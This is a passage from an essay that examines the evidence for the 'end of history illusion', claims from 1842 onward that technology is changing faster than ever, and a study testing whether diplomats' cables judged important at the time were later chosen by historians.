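If people recall more change than they predict, they may be underestimating how much they will change or exaggerating how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation with data from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They compared the samples using a similarity score that would be 1 if two sets of answers were identical. The two MIDUS measurements scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, people's current and recalled personalities scored 0.51, while their current and predicted personalities scored 0.65. Recollections therefore seemed about right, and people seemed to predict too little change.

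This check is weaker than it looks because, as Jarrett points out, MIDUS used a different personality questionnaire. The samples also differed. Quoidbach and colleagues recruited theirs through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and 80 percent were women, compared with 55 percent of the American sample.

Measurement error is a bigger problem, because it affects the scores unequally. When people answer a questionnaire twice, ten years apart, their answers differ partly because their mood is different or they understand a question differently. Such errors make the two sets of answers less similar even if nobody's personality has changed. Someone who rates their present and future selves in one sitting is in the same mood for both, and can remember the first set of answers while giving the second. We should therefore expect a lower score from the MIDUS measurements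 than from the predictions, even if the predictions were perfect.

The error can be large. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. According to *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), the reliability of personality measures ranges from about 0.4 to 0.9. After correction for this, the estimated stability of personality from one year to the next is 0.98, which compounds to about 0.82 over ten years. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.64, two real sessions would give a correlation of:

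0.82 × 0.64 ≈ 0.52.

This matches the MIDUS score, even though the predictors in this example overestimate change, expecting their personalities to be less stable (0.65) than people's personalities really are (0.82). The example uses a reliability of 0.64 because that reproduces the score, and most of the studies behind the stability estimate covered less than ten years. The similarity score also differs slightly from an ordinary correlation, since it falls if everyone shifts in the same direction. The calculation therefore shows only that we cannot use the check to tell whether people underestimate future change, not that they overestimate it. Ferguson (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Normal and Disordered Personality Across the Life Span*, also found that measurement error significantly lowers estimates of personality stability.

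### When "no change" is the best guess

Jarrett also objects that people may know they will change without knowing in which direction. This problem would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Suppose a man rates his extraversion at 4 out of 7 and thinks he is equally likely to be at 3 or 5 in ten years. His best single guess is 4, so the researchers record a predicted change of zero, even though he is certain he will move by a point. Ten years later he knows which way he went and reports a change of 1.

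This is true of uncertain quantities in general. If *c* is someone's current score and *X* is their future score, then:

|average of *X* − *c*| ≤ average of |*X* − *c*|.

The left side is the change implied by a best guess, and the right side is the change that people will experience on average. They are equal only when the direction of change is certain, so people who judged their chances perfectly would still appear to have the illusion.

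The questions about preferences have a similar problem. Suppose each of a person's five preferences has a 40 percent chance of changing within ten years. On average, two will change. But each one is more likely to stay the same, so a sensible person answers "the same" five times and appears to predict no change.

There is a hint that this happened. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for clarity. They report in their supplementary material that the effect was also statistically significant on the original scale, but only about a third as large (a standardized coefficient of 0.06 instead of 0.19).

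Their best reply to this objection is a follow-up in which 1,163 people rated how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They did not have to guess a direction, and they still predicted less change than older people recalled. This solves most of the problem, though Jarrett thinks it doesn't solve all of it, and the rating is so general that nobody can check it against measured change. Another follow-up had 613 people both recall and predict, and found the same gap. This makes it unlikely that the two groups had merely understood the questionnaire differently.

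### The dispute over life satisfaction

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared people's predictions of their life satisfaction with their later ratings. They used data from 2,390 MIDUS participants, who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three surveys roughly nine years apart. In the second survey, participants also predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years.

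Harris and Busseri found that 36 percent of participants had expected too little change, most of them because they expected none. Another 38 percent were accurate to the nearest point, and 26 percent had expected too much. The researchers concluded that the illusion did not describe most people, who "either were accurate or anticipated too much change". But 74 percent were either accurate or expected too little, and expecting too little was a more common mistake than expecting too much.

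The average rating barely changed over the three surveys, from 7.91 to 7.98 to 7.94. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that a steady average can hide a lot of individual change, just as the average height of a skyscraper's lifts stays much the same while each one goes up and down all day. In their own analysis of 3,909 MIDUS participants, ratings changed more than people had predicted from the early forties to the early seventies. People over 75 seemed to have expected too much change, but there were few of them.

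In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) then reran the comparison on their original sample and got almost the same result. Ratings had changed by 0.97 points on average, and participants had predicted a change of 0.82. That calculation ignores whether a rating went up or down. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that participants had expected 0.26 points more improvement than they got.

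Two imaginary people show how both results can be true. Ann and Ben each rate their lives at 7 and expect to reach 8. Ten years later, Ann is at 9 and Ben is at 5.

| | Expected | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Average directional change | +1 | 0 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 2 |

Ann and Ben each predicted a gain of one point. Ann gained two and Ben lost two, so on average there was no improvement, and the pair had been too optimistic. But each of them changed by two points, so both had also underestimated how much they would change. Busseri and Harris found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, those in their sixties were about right, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

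Absolute change is the right measure for the illusion as Quoidbach and colleagues define it, but measurement error and uncertainty distort it. A man whose satisfaction is always 7.5 has to choose between 7 and 8 each time. If he picks at random in two surveys, his rating will change by half a point on average, even though his satisfaction hasn't changed. Errors of this kind could easily account for the 0.15-point gap between 0.97 and 0.82. Random errors largely cancel out in the directional averages, so the finding about excessive optimism is more secure.

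In Harris and Busseri's paper, people's current ratings were also a better guide to the ratings they gave nine years later (a correlation of 0.52) than their predictions were (0.36). These correlations describe how people ranked against one another, so they do not show that most individuals would have forecast better by expecting no change, and many who had expected none were wrong.

### Newer studies

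Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found the gap between recalled and predicted change in both the United States and Japan. It was larger among Americans:

| Gap between recalled and predicted change | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 0.338 | 0.156 |
| Personality | 0.156 | 0.050 |

These results show that the pattern extends beyond viewers of a French television programme. They do not show that it is an illusion, because Haas and Omura compared recollections with predictions and had no measure of actual change. Their American figures for life satisfaction come from MIDUS, so they are not independent of the earlier dispute, but the personality study used new samples of 815 Americans and 794 Japanese.

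Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two reasons why people might expect to stay the same. People like to think well of themselves and believe they know themselves, and the prospect of change threatens both beliefs. Imagining a new self is also harder than remembering an old one, and people may mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. That would be another case of judging by how easily examples come to mind.

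Haas and Omura found some support for the first explanation. In both countries, people who were more confident that they knew themselves showed a larger gap for personality. Americans with higher self-esteem showed a larger gap for both personality and life satisfaction, but in Japan self-esteem was not associated with a larger gap for life satisfaction. These are correlations, and a person with a clear idea of who they are may have good reason to expect to stay that way.

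Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, extended the question to politics. They surveyed 468 American undergraduates about their party loyalties and their views on issues such as abortion, immigration and healthcare. Some students recalled their views from five years earlier, and others predicted their views five years ahead. Luke and Westberg report "strong suggestive evidence" of the illusion. But the students were 20 on average, so the study compared recalled change from about 15 to 20 with predicted change from about 20 to 25. Views may really change more in adolescence than in the early twenties, and the study did not compare recalled and predicted change over the same period of life, as the 2013 studies had.

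### From persons to societies

Francis Fukuyama made the phrase "end of history" famous in 1989 by suggesting that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. Others have linked the psychological finding to society too. The Long Now Foundation's *Time and the End of History Illusion*, for example, pairs it with a passage arguing that modern media have stripped political and historical events of meaning. But separate evidence is needed to show that people who expect their own lives to settle down expect the same of the world.

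Jarrett asked in 2013 whether the bias would apply to predictions about other people, or about human culture in general. There is some reason to doubt that it applies to predictions about other people. Quoidbach and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Renoult and others, *You'll change more than I will*, which compared adults' predictions of their own and others' preferences. If people expect stability mainly of themselves, they may not expect it of their society.

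Even if people do misjudge how much individuals change, we could not infer from this how societies change. Most people's life satisfaction changed over the MIDUS surveys but the national average did not, so someone who expected both to stay the same would have been right only about the average. A society can also change when individuals do not. If nobody changed their mind after the age of 25, public opinion could still be transformed as older people died and younger ones replaced them.

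The proposed causes do not apply equally well to society either. People who are proud of their own character may be reluctant to imagine it changing, but surveys on moral decline suggest that most people are less pleased with the character of their society. Difficulty imagining change is a better explanation, because anyone who finds it hard to picture their own tastes in ten years will probably find it even harder to picture new laws, customs and machines.

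None of the studies described here asked people to predict how their society would change. Luke and Westberg came closest, but they asked students to predict their own political views. Mastroianni and Dana showed that people often overestimate how far public opinion has already moved. A test would also need to ask people what share of the public will, in ten years, support a policy such as limiting immigration, and then survey the public ten years later. Researchers should ask for a range as well as a single figure, so that people who expect a large change but don't know its direction can say so.

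### A watershed with nothing after it

If people do think about societies in this way, the illusion would lead them to exaggerate the importance of the present, because they would believe that a long period of change had just ended and that society had taken its lasting form in their own time. Today's decisions would also seem to matter more. A person who expects a new constitution to last for centuries would think the year of its adoption more important than someone who expects it to be rewritten in twenty years would.

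But the same illusion would lead people to underestimate future change, so they would be slow to believe predictions of upheaval, even correct ones. This resembles normalcy bias, though normalcy bias concerns how people interpret signs of trouble that are already visible.

The illusion is therefore a poor explanation for the belief that the world is about to change more than ever before, because it should lead people to expect less change. Sceptics cannot use it to dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress. Enthusiasts also have little basis for using it to defend those forecasts, because it is still uncertain whether people underestimate change even in their own lives.

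## Has technological change always seemed fastest now?

For nearly two centuries, people in industrial countries have been saying that technology is changing faster than ever before. Several generations in a row can say this and all be right if change keeps accelerating, so the record does not prove that the latest one is fooling itself, though sceptics sometimes treat it as proof. Whether they were right depends largely on what they meant by "fast", and most of them did not measure anything.

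### Claims from 1842 to 2001

In 1842 a journalist known only as "W." wrote that "the annihilation of space and time is beginning to be no fable". By then steamships had crossed the Atlantic, and inventors had learned to make pictures with light and send news by electricity. Fyfe's *Digital Victorians* presents W. as typical of a century in which people thought they were living in a time of transition. Two years later Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore, and expectations rose further. According to *19th-century cyberspace* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of Standage's book, many otherwise sensible people thought the telegraph would bring permanent peace, since nations in instant contact could hardly misunderstand one another.

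Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, also noticed the resemblance, remarking in *Early Internet history* (2018) that if you replace "telegraph" with "internet", you get the hype of 1995 to 2000. The excitement about the telegraph may have been warranted, since Standage argues that it changed society more than the internet had. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Review of 'The Victorian Internet'*, his reason is that messages in 1840s America travelled by boat, train or horse, whereas the first users of the internet already had telephones, radio and television.

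Comparing each invention with what it replaced is a sensible way to judge it, but Standage was writing in 1998 and could compare the telegraph only with the early internet. Fast messages were not completely new in the 1840s. In 1791 the Chappe brothers used an optical telegraph to send a message ten miles in four minutes, or 150 miles an hour. But the lines of signal towers that followed were expensive and did not work in the dark.

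The American physician George Beard thought that modern life was making people ill. His *American Nervousness* (1881) blamed steam power, the periodical press, the telegraph, the sciences and "the mental activity of women" for a spread of "nervousness", by which he meant a shortage of nerve-force. His summary of the theory gives no figures, and nobody could measure nerve-force. Another physician, Mitchell, was reporting an impression when he wrote, in the preface to the 1891 edition of his *Wear and Tear, or Hints for the Overworked*, that the rate of change in American education, dress, diet and habits surprised "even the most watchful American observer".

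Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, compared his century with earlier history by counting inventions. According to The Speaker's review of his book *The Wonderful Century* (1898), he found thirteen inventions of the first rank in the nineteenth century and seven in all earlier history. A longer table, which a newspaper reprinted as *Inventions of the Century*, adds scientific discoveries and lists 24 advances for the nineteenth century and 15 for all earlier history. A review in The Saturday Review joked that the age seemed to believe "the proper study of mankind is the Nineteenth Century". Another reviewer, in *New Books*, allowed that Wallace might be right about mechanical and chemical inventions but thought him gravely mistaken about intellectual development.

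In *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his memoir, the historian Henry Adams tried to measure technological change by the useful power the world obtained from coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because better engines drew three or four times as much power from a ton of coal by the end of the period. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it for every ten years going back, which gave a plausible 234 horsepower for 1835. Adams expected that by 2000 every American would control unlimited power and would find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth.

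Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) divided the past 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. Toffler wrote that people had spent some 650 of these lifetimes in caves, and that most of the material goods in daily use had appeared in the 800th. But an inventory of goods in use today will always favour recent inventions, because people have thrown away many of the older ones.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He said that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He had good data on computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that speed per $1,000 had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. For technology as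 a whole, he relied on looser comparisons, such as the claim that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole nineteenth century.

### How several generations can all be right

Suppose an index of technology stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. Over 25 years it is multiplied by 1.02²⁵, or about 1.64. Three successive generations would then see the following:

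| Generation | Index at start | Index at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.0 | 164.1 | 64.1 |
| Second | 164.1 | 269.2 | 105.1 |
| Third | 269.2 | 441.6 | 172.4 |

As with the steadily growing economy described earlier, each gain is the largest yet, although the growth rate never changes. Two people could argue indefinitely without either making a factual mistake if one means the gain and the other means the rate.

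Wallace's claim that one century had outdone all earlier history is less remarkable than it sounds. It is true of any quantity that more than doubles in a century, because the amount added is then larger than everything accumulated before. Growth of only 0.7 percent a year is enough, and at that steady rate the claim would be true of every century.

Adams's figures raise the same difficulty. His coal series doubled every ten years, growing at a steady rate of about 7.2 percent a year for six decades. His "acceleration" comes from the period before 1820, where he admitted his statistics ran out. He proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that "theory may assume what it likes". Power use very likely did grow more slowly before 1800, but he assumed this rather than measured it.

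He also assumed that the ten-year doubling would last. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the world's power by 1,024 by the year 2000. World energy use rose roughly tenfold over the twentieth century, and more efficient engines cannot explain a gap that size. Still, Adams had reason to distrust people who expected growth to stop. He recalled that fifty years earlier, scientists had wrongly assumed that the acceleration could not last.

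Kurzweil's 20,000 years can be reconstructed. If progress doubles its speed every decade, and each decade counts at the speed it reaches by its end, the century contains:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress.

If the speed rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Either way, the figure follows entirely from the assumed doubling time. Someone in 1901 who assumed the same ten-year doubling would have reached the same total for the twentieth century, measured at the speed of 1901, so the number cannot show that the twenty-first century is special. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* raised the more basic objection that it is unclear what "progress" means here. Human knowledge and well-being, unlike a computer's speed, have no unit that everybody accepts.

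### When did people start saying this?

If people had been equally convinced of rapid change in centuries when little changed, that would be strong evidence of a permanent bias. Fyfe quotes the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg's warning that the past can look like "an unbroken stream of proclamations that man is living an epochal moment". But many earlier proclamations of this kind concerned religion or the fall of empires rather than technology.

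Between roughly 1750 and 1850, according to the historian Reinhart Koselleck, educated Europeans stopped expecting the future to resemble the past and began to feel that history itself was speeding up. Sustained economic growth began at about the same time, first in Britain and then elsewhere, which suggests that people were responding to something real. They may still have exaggerated the change, since the period also produced far more newspapers that could spread exaggerated claims.

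The sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes between the acceleration of technology, social change, and the pace of daily life. One can speed up without the others. A washing machine is faster than a washboard and ought to make the day less hurried, but people may fill the time they save. Beard's complaint was mainly about the pace of life, so evidence about the number of inventions would not have shown whether he was right.

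### How lists of milestones produce acceleration

Wallace's score of thirteen to seven depends heavily on how he grouped the entries. He counted railways and steamships separately, as well as the telegraph and telephone, and gas and electric lighting. Combining each pair reduces the thirteen to ten. Among the older inventions, he counted the barometer and thermometer as one. Separating them and adding paper and vaccination raises the seven to ten. Vaccination dates from the 1790s, but Wallace dismissed it as a delusion.

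Regrouping the inventions can erase the century's lead in Wallace's count, but it cannot make the two rates equal. Ten inventions in one century is still about fifty times the rate of ten in the roughly 5,000 years since writing began. Some of that difference is surely real, but some reflects poor records, since nobody knows who first made soap or fitted a horse with a padded collar, and the many small improvements behind each now look like a single invention.

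A later and much more ambitious list shows how far this merging can go. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, identifies 14 milestones between the domestication of fire and artificial intelligence. Electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane share one entry, which he dates to about 1903. The internet and AI have separate entries, each shared with related developments. Some of Wallace's thirteen great inventions of the nineteenth century appear as parts of two entries, and the rest are missing. A list covering 700,000 years has to be coarser than one covering recorded history, but this one also groups developments around 1900 more coarsely than those around 2000.

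Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has been working on such lists for over twenty years, and Kurzweil's best-known evidence of acceleration came from him. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains how he made the original. He pooled 302 milestones from several timelines and found that they clustered around 28 dates, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the internet. To get from dates to an amount of change, he defined:

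importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone.

He then assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important. The change each one introduced is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so shorter gaps mean more change. On his list, 316 years separate the Renaissance from the Industrial Revolution, while 45 years separate the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy from the internet. Because the formula uses only the spacing of the dates and doesn't compare what the inventions did, it gives the later cluster seven times as much change as the Renaissance, although the Renaissance entry includes the printing press, the scientific method and Europe's discovery of the Americas.

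Kurzweil used these data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that progress was heading for a singularity, a period of change so fast that it would break with all earlier history. An exasperated Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that two of his fourteen sets of milestones were not independent of the rest, as he had said when he published them. One had reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A further set came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil had then added the average of the earlier sets as if it were a new one and claimed fifteen independent sources.

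Others doubted the method itself. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, had already asked whether people who find such trends are just playing "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary choice of milestones. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, Modis himself recalled an acquaintance telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. People know more about recent events, he wrote, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. This is more damaging than any of his complaints about the data because it could produce the whole pattern by itself.

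Suppose an equally important event happens every year and people remember fewer of them as time passes. A historian in 2000 lists the events of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 years earlier, which fall in 1990, 1980, 1960, 1920, 1840 and 1680. The gaps shrink from 160 years to 10. A historian in 1900 with the same habits lists 1890, 1880, 1860, 1820, 1740 and 1580, and finds the same gaps. Both would conclude that history was accelerating towards a climax in their own time, although events had happened at a constant rate.

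The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if you draw Kurzweil's graph up to any past date, the explosion seems to arrive just then. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend the graph into the future, and said its only purpose was to show that change had accelerated in the past. But the graph cannot show that either if people forget or merge older milestones. Kurzweil's series on computer speed is much better evidence, because the speed of a 1950 machine does not depend on how well people remember it.

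### Modis's alternative

Modis expects change to follow an S-curve, which resembles exponential growth at first and then levels off. He is right that an exponential curve has no "knee" where it suddenly takes off. It grows by the same percentage each year, so the apparent bend moves if you change the vertical scale, and an observer in any year can draw the graph so that rapid growth seems to be starting now.

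Modis's S-curve has problems too. In 2012 he compared the dates the two curves predicted for the next milestones. The exponential curve gave 2009, 2015 and 2018, and the S-curve gave 2033. He later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three early milestones had appeared (he now dated the first to 2008). This supports the S-curve only if nothing in those years counts as a milestone, and Modis has no rule for rejecting candidates an enthusiast could nominate, such as the smartphone, gene editing or deep learning.

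His 2026 list adds AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before the S-curve had predicted one. AI came 28 years after the internet, which had come 46 years after the milestone before it, so by his own formula change had sped up again. In 2012 he put the peak in the mid-1990s, but by 2026 he had moved it to the early twenty-first century, with AI at the top of the curve and a smaller cluster of milestones expected around 2050. S-curves are also easy to fit too early. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population, and it has gone far beyond that.

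Modis and Kurzweil both consider the present especially important, though they disagree about much else. Kurzweil thinks an explosion of technological change is close, while Modis says that people born in the baby boom will have seen more change than anyone before or after them.

### Measures that disagree

Economic statistics avoid the problem of choosing milestones. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) reports that output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, compared with about 1.8 percent in the previous half-century and about 1.6 percent between 1970 and 2014. By this measure, change was fastest in the middle of the twentieth century.

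Even here, the choice between rates and amounts matters. If output per hour is set at 100 in 1920, it reaches about 400 in 1970 and 800 in 2014 at Gordon's rates. It rose by an average of about 6 points a year in the first period and 9 in the second. An American in 2014 could correctly say that productivity was rising by more each year than it had during the earlier boom, even though the growth rate had fallen by nearly half.

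Gordon also bases his case on living standards. Between 1870 and 1940, most American city homes got electric light, running water and indoor toilets, and a household can make those changes only once. Critics argue that official figures miss much of the value of free digital services. Gordon replies that the figures missed even more of the value of clean water and electric light. That seems right, though both are hard to measure reliably.

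Patent records suggest instead that innovation has come in three waves. Bryan Kelly and colleagues, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), compared the wording of American patents going back to 1840. They classed a patent as a breakthrough if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. Breakthroughs clustered in the second half of the nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and in a period beginning around 1980. This supports both Wallace's generation and the computer generation in believing that they lived through unusually rapid change. The method doesn't rely on hindsight about which inventions became famous, but it covers only patented inventions and cannot assess the newest patents until others have followed them.

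In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner counted the innovations in a reference history of science and technology, divided by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. The decline depends heavily on dividing by population. The world's population grew enormously after 1873, mostly in places where few people had the schooling or money to become inventors, so innovations per person could fall while the total rose. Critics such as John Smart also objected that much recent innovation is hidden inside machines, where the compiler of a history is unlikely to notice it. Modis's milestones become more frequent towards the present, while Huebner's innovations per person decline, which is a good reason not to rely on lists to show that change is speeding up or slowing down.

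*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measures research productivity, or how much progress each researcher produces. It is often cited as evidence that progress itself is slowing, but technology can keep improving at the same rate while each researcher contributes less, if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved roughly every 13 years. None of these studies covers recent enough years to show much effect from recent AI.

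### Who had the best case?

Surveys cannot settle the question. For decades, pollsters have asked people whether science makes our way of life change too fast, in both the American General Social Survey and the European Union's Eurobarometer. About six in ten Europeans agreed in 2005 and again in 2010, and about half of Americans did in the mid-2010s. But someone who agrees may think change is speeding up, or may just dislike its present speed. The surveys also began long after Beard and Adams wrote, so they cannot show whether people in 1900 felt less hurried.

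Judged by productivity and living standards, Americans born around 1890 have the strongest claim to have lived through the fastest technological change. They grew up with horses and oil lamps, and those who reached 80 had seen antibiotics, television, nuclear weapons and a landing on the moon. For communication, the strongest claim probably belongs to people who were adults when the telegraph arrived, since news that had taken days or weeks began to arrive in minutes. For computing, people who lived through the second half of the twentieth century have the strongest claim, and Kurzweil's data support it well.

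Adams wrote just before the half-century in which American productivity grew fastest. He was very wrong about how much power people would control in 2000, but right that the change he had seen would continue. An early reader who dismissed him because people always say such things would have been badly unprepared for that change.

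## Can people tell at the time that an event is historic?

Anyone who calls an event historic on the day it happens is predicting what later historians will think of it. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody, however well informed, could know an event's significance at the time, because it depends on what follows. Researchers have since tested a version of his claim on almost two million messages between American diplomats. Messages that looked important when they were sent were far more likely than others to interest later historians. Even so, historians passed over nearly all of the messages that had looked important.

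### The ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an observer, the Ideal Chronicler, who "knows whatever happens the moment it happens, even in other minds". Uebel (2017) explains in *Philosophy of History and History of Philosophy of Science* that the Chronicler writes everything down immediately and never has to correct it. In 1618 he could have recorded that rebels in Prague had thrown three officials out of a window, but he could not have written "The Thirty Years War begins now", because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

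Danto called descriptions of this kind narrative sentences. They describe one event but also refer to a later one, so they are true only if the later event happens. In *What did Danto show?*, Northcott (2026) repeats another of Danto's examples, the birth of Isaac Newton. At the time, the Chronicler could record the birth of a boy, but not the birth of a famous scientist.

Normally, the more people find out about an event, the better they can explain it. Northcott points out that in Danto's cases, investigating further at the time doesn't help, because the missing facts do not exist yet. Even with perfect intelligence reports from every court in Europe, the Chronicler could not have known what would happen in 1648.

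Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, notes that only the Chronicle's latest entries lack a record of what came after them. By 1648 it would contain both the events in Prague and the peace, and a historian could connect them. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. A man asleep in another country becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, but nobody would say that an observer at his bedside had missed something about him. This objection does not help anyone judge the present, because if importance is largely a relation to later events, contemporaries still cannot know the events that would settle it.

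Northcott doubts that Danto's problem is unique to history. When a population of animals splits in two, biologists cannot tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. He also distinguishes Danto's problem from a similar one, in which people lack the idea they need to understand what has already happened. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley without noticing the marks that glaciers had left all around them. The glaciers had melted long before, so the two men did not miss the marks because they were too early. People can therefore overlook what is important about their own time even when it has already happened.

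Danto's argument rules out certainty about the future, but not good guesses. A well-informed diplomat in 1618 might have given sensible odds on a long war. The argument applies equally to people who think the present is ordinary, since they cannot know what will follow either.

Some events, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, seemed historic from the start and still do. But these are only the cases people judged correctly. To find out how well people judge the events of their own time, researchers also have to count the events that were hailed but that historians later forgot, and the ignored ones that historians only later recognized as important.

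### Two million diplomatic cables

In an ideal test, according to *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), experts would rate every event as it happened, including the trivial ones, and another team would rate the same events decades later. Nobody has such data, so the researchers used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979, with each cable standing in for an event. Most of the cables dealt with routine matters such as officials' travel plans.

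The researchers used 22 pieces of information attached to each cable to estimate how important it had seemed at the time. A secret classification raised the estimate, as did the word "Cherokee", which marked cables for the president or the secretary of state. Labels for administrative business lowered it. Two historians who knew the period helped choose the items and their weights after closely reading hundreds of cables.

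To find out which cables historians later considered important, the team used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. Government historians compile it decades after the events, and the law requires it to be "thorough, accurate, and reliable". The historians had included 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,130.

The team then chose a cut-off and treated every cable scoring above it as a prediction that historians would select it. They also trained a machine-learning model to make the same prediction from much more information. The results for 1979, the year on which they tested the model, were as follows:

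| | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct selections | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Misses | 151 | 141 |
| Correct rejections | 320,733 | 321,313 |

### Far better than chance, and usually wrong

Historians selected 168 cables from 1979 and left out 321,486. The importance score flagged 17 of the 168, or 10.1 percent, and 753 of the others, or 0.234 percent. The likelihood ratio of a high score is therefore:

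10.1 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 43.

A high score multiplied the odds of selection by about 43, so it was strong evidence. But the odds had been tiny to begin with:

1 to 1,914 × 43 ≈ 1 to 44.

Only 17 of the 770 flagged cables, or 2.2 percent, were in the official record. This is the smoke alarm's problem again, in a house where fires are much rarer. If the score flagged the same shares of historic and ordinary cables but historic ones were more common, most of its selections could have been right:

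| Ordinary cables for each historic one | Share of flagged cables that are historic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,914 (actual figure for 1979) | 2.2% |

Risi and colleagues ran their own tests on samples with different proportions of ordinary cables and also found that performance fell as the proportion rose. They concluded that contemporary impressions become less indicative of historical importance as insignificant events multiply. It would be more accurate to say that the impressions are just as informative, but important events are harder to identify when they make up a smaller share of the total.

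The cables with the highest importance scores were four percentage points more likely to be selected than those with the lowest. That is a large difference, because fewer than one cable in a thousand is selected, which makes a 4 percent chance more than 40 times the average. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) cited the same four-point gap when it reported that the scores corresponded "only weakly" with selection.

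The score failed to flag 151 of the 168 cables that historians selected, or 90 percent. About one in 2,125 unflagged cables was historic, compared with one in 1,915 among all cables, so the lack of a flag was very weak evidence that a cable was unimportant.

### Did the diplomats overrate their own time?

The historian Matthew Connelly, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that "there's a kind of narcissism of the present". With five false alarms for every miss, the importance score seems to support him. But the balance between the two errors depends on how many cables are flagged:

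false alarms − misses = flagged cables − historic cables.

The importance score produced 602 more false alarms than misses (753 against 151) because the researchers flagged 602 more cables than turned out to be historic (770 against 168). If they had flagged exactly 168, false alarms and misses would have been equal, however good or bad the diplomats' judgement was.

The researchers, not diplomats, set the cut-off that classed 770 cables from 1979 as historic. They chose the one with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cables that are historic with the share of historic cables that are flagged, and is low if either is low. A different aim gives a different balance of misses and false alarms. When the researchers tuned the machine-learning model to help archivists, it discarded 96 percent of cables and kept 80 percent of the historic ones. Applied to the 1979 cables, those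 percentages would mean about 34 misses and 12,700 false alarms. The larger number of false alarms would result from the change in aim, not from greater self-importance.

The study therefore shows how well impressions formed at the time separated historic cables from ordinary ones. It cannot show that diplomats exaggerated the importance of their time, because they did not say which cables, or how many, they expected historians to value.

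### A model that could use the text

The researchers tried to build something like Danto's Chronicler with a machine-learning model. It could use all the information attached to each cable as well as the message itself, which they had reduced to a mixture of 500 topics based on its words. They trained the model on cables from 1973 to 1978, labeled to show which ones historians had selected, and tested it on cables from 1979.

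The model flagged 200 cables, and 27 of them, or 13.5 percent, were in the official record. Its likelihood ratio was about 299, seven times that of the importance score, mostly because it produced fewer false alarms. It still missed 84 percent of the historic cables (141).

One advantage of the model was that it could distinguish sensitive messages from consequential ones. The two cables that the importance score most confidently misidentified as historic reported highly sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, and the model correctly rejected both. Its most confident correct selection was a cable about negotiations over Namibia's independence. It also ranked "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" very highly, although that cable had been sent with no mark of urgency and no restrictions on who could read it.

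Together, the two methods flagged 938 cables and found 41 of the 168. They had only three of those 41 in common.

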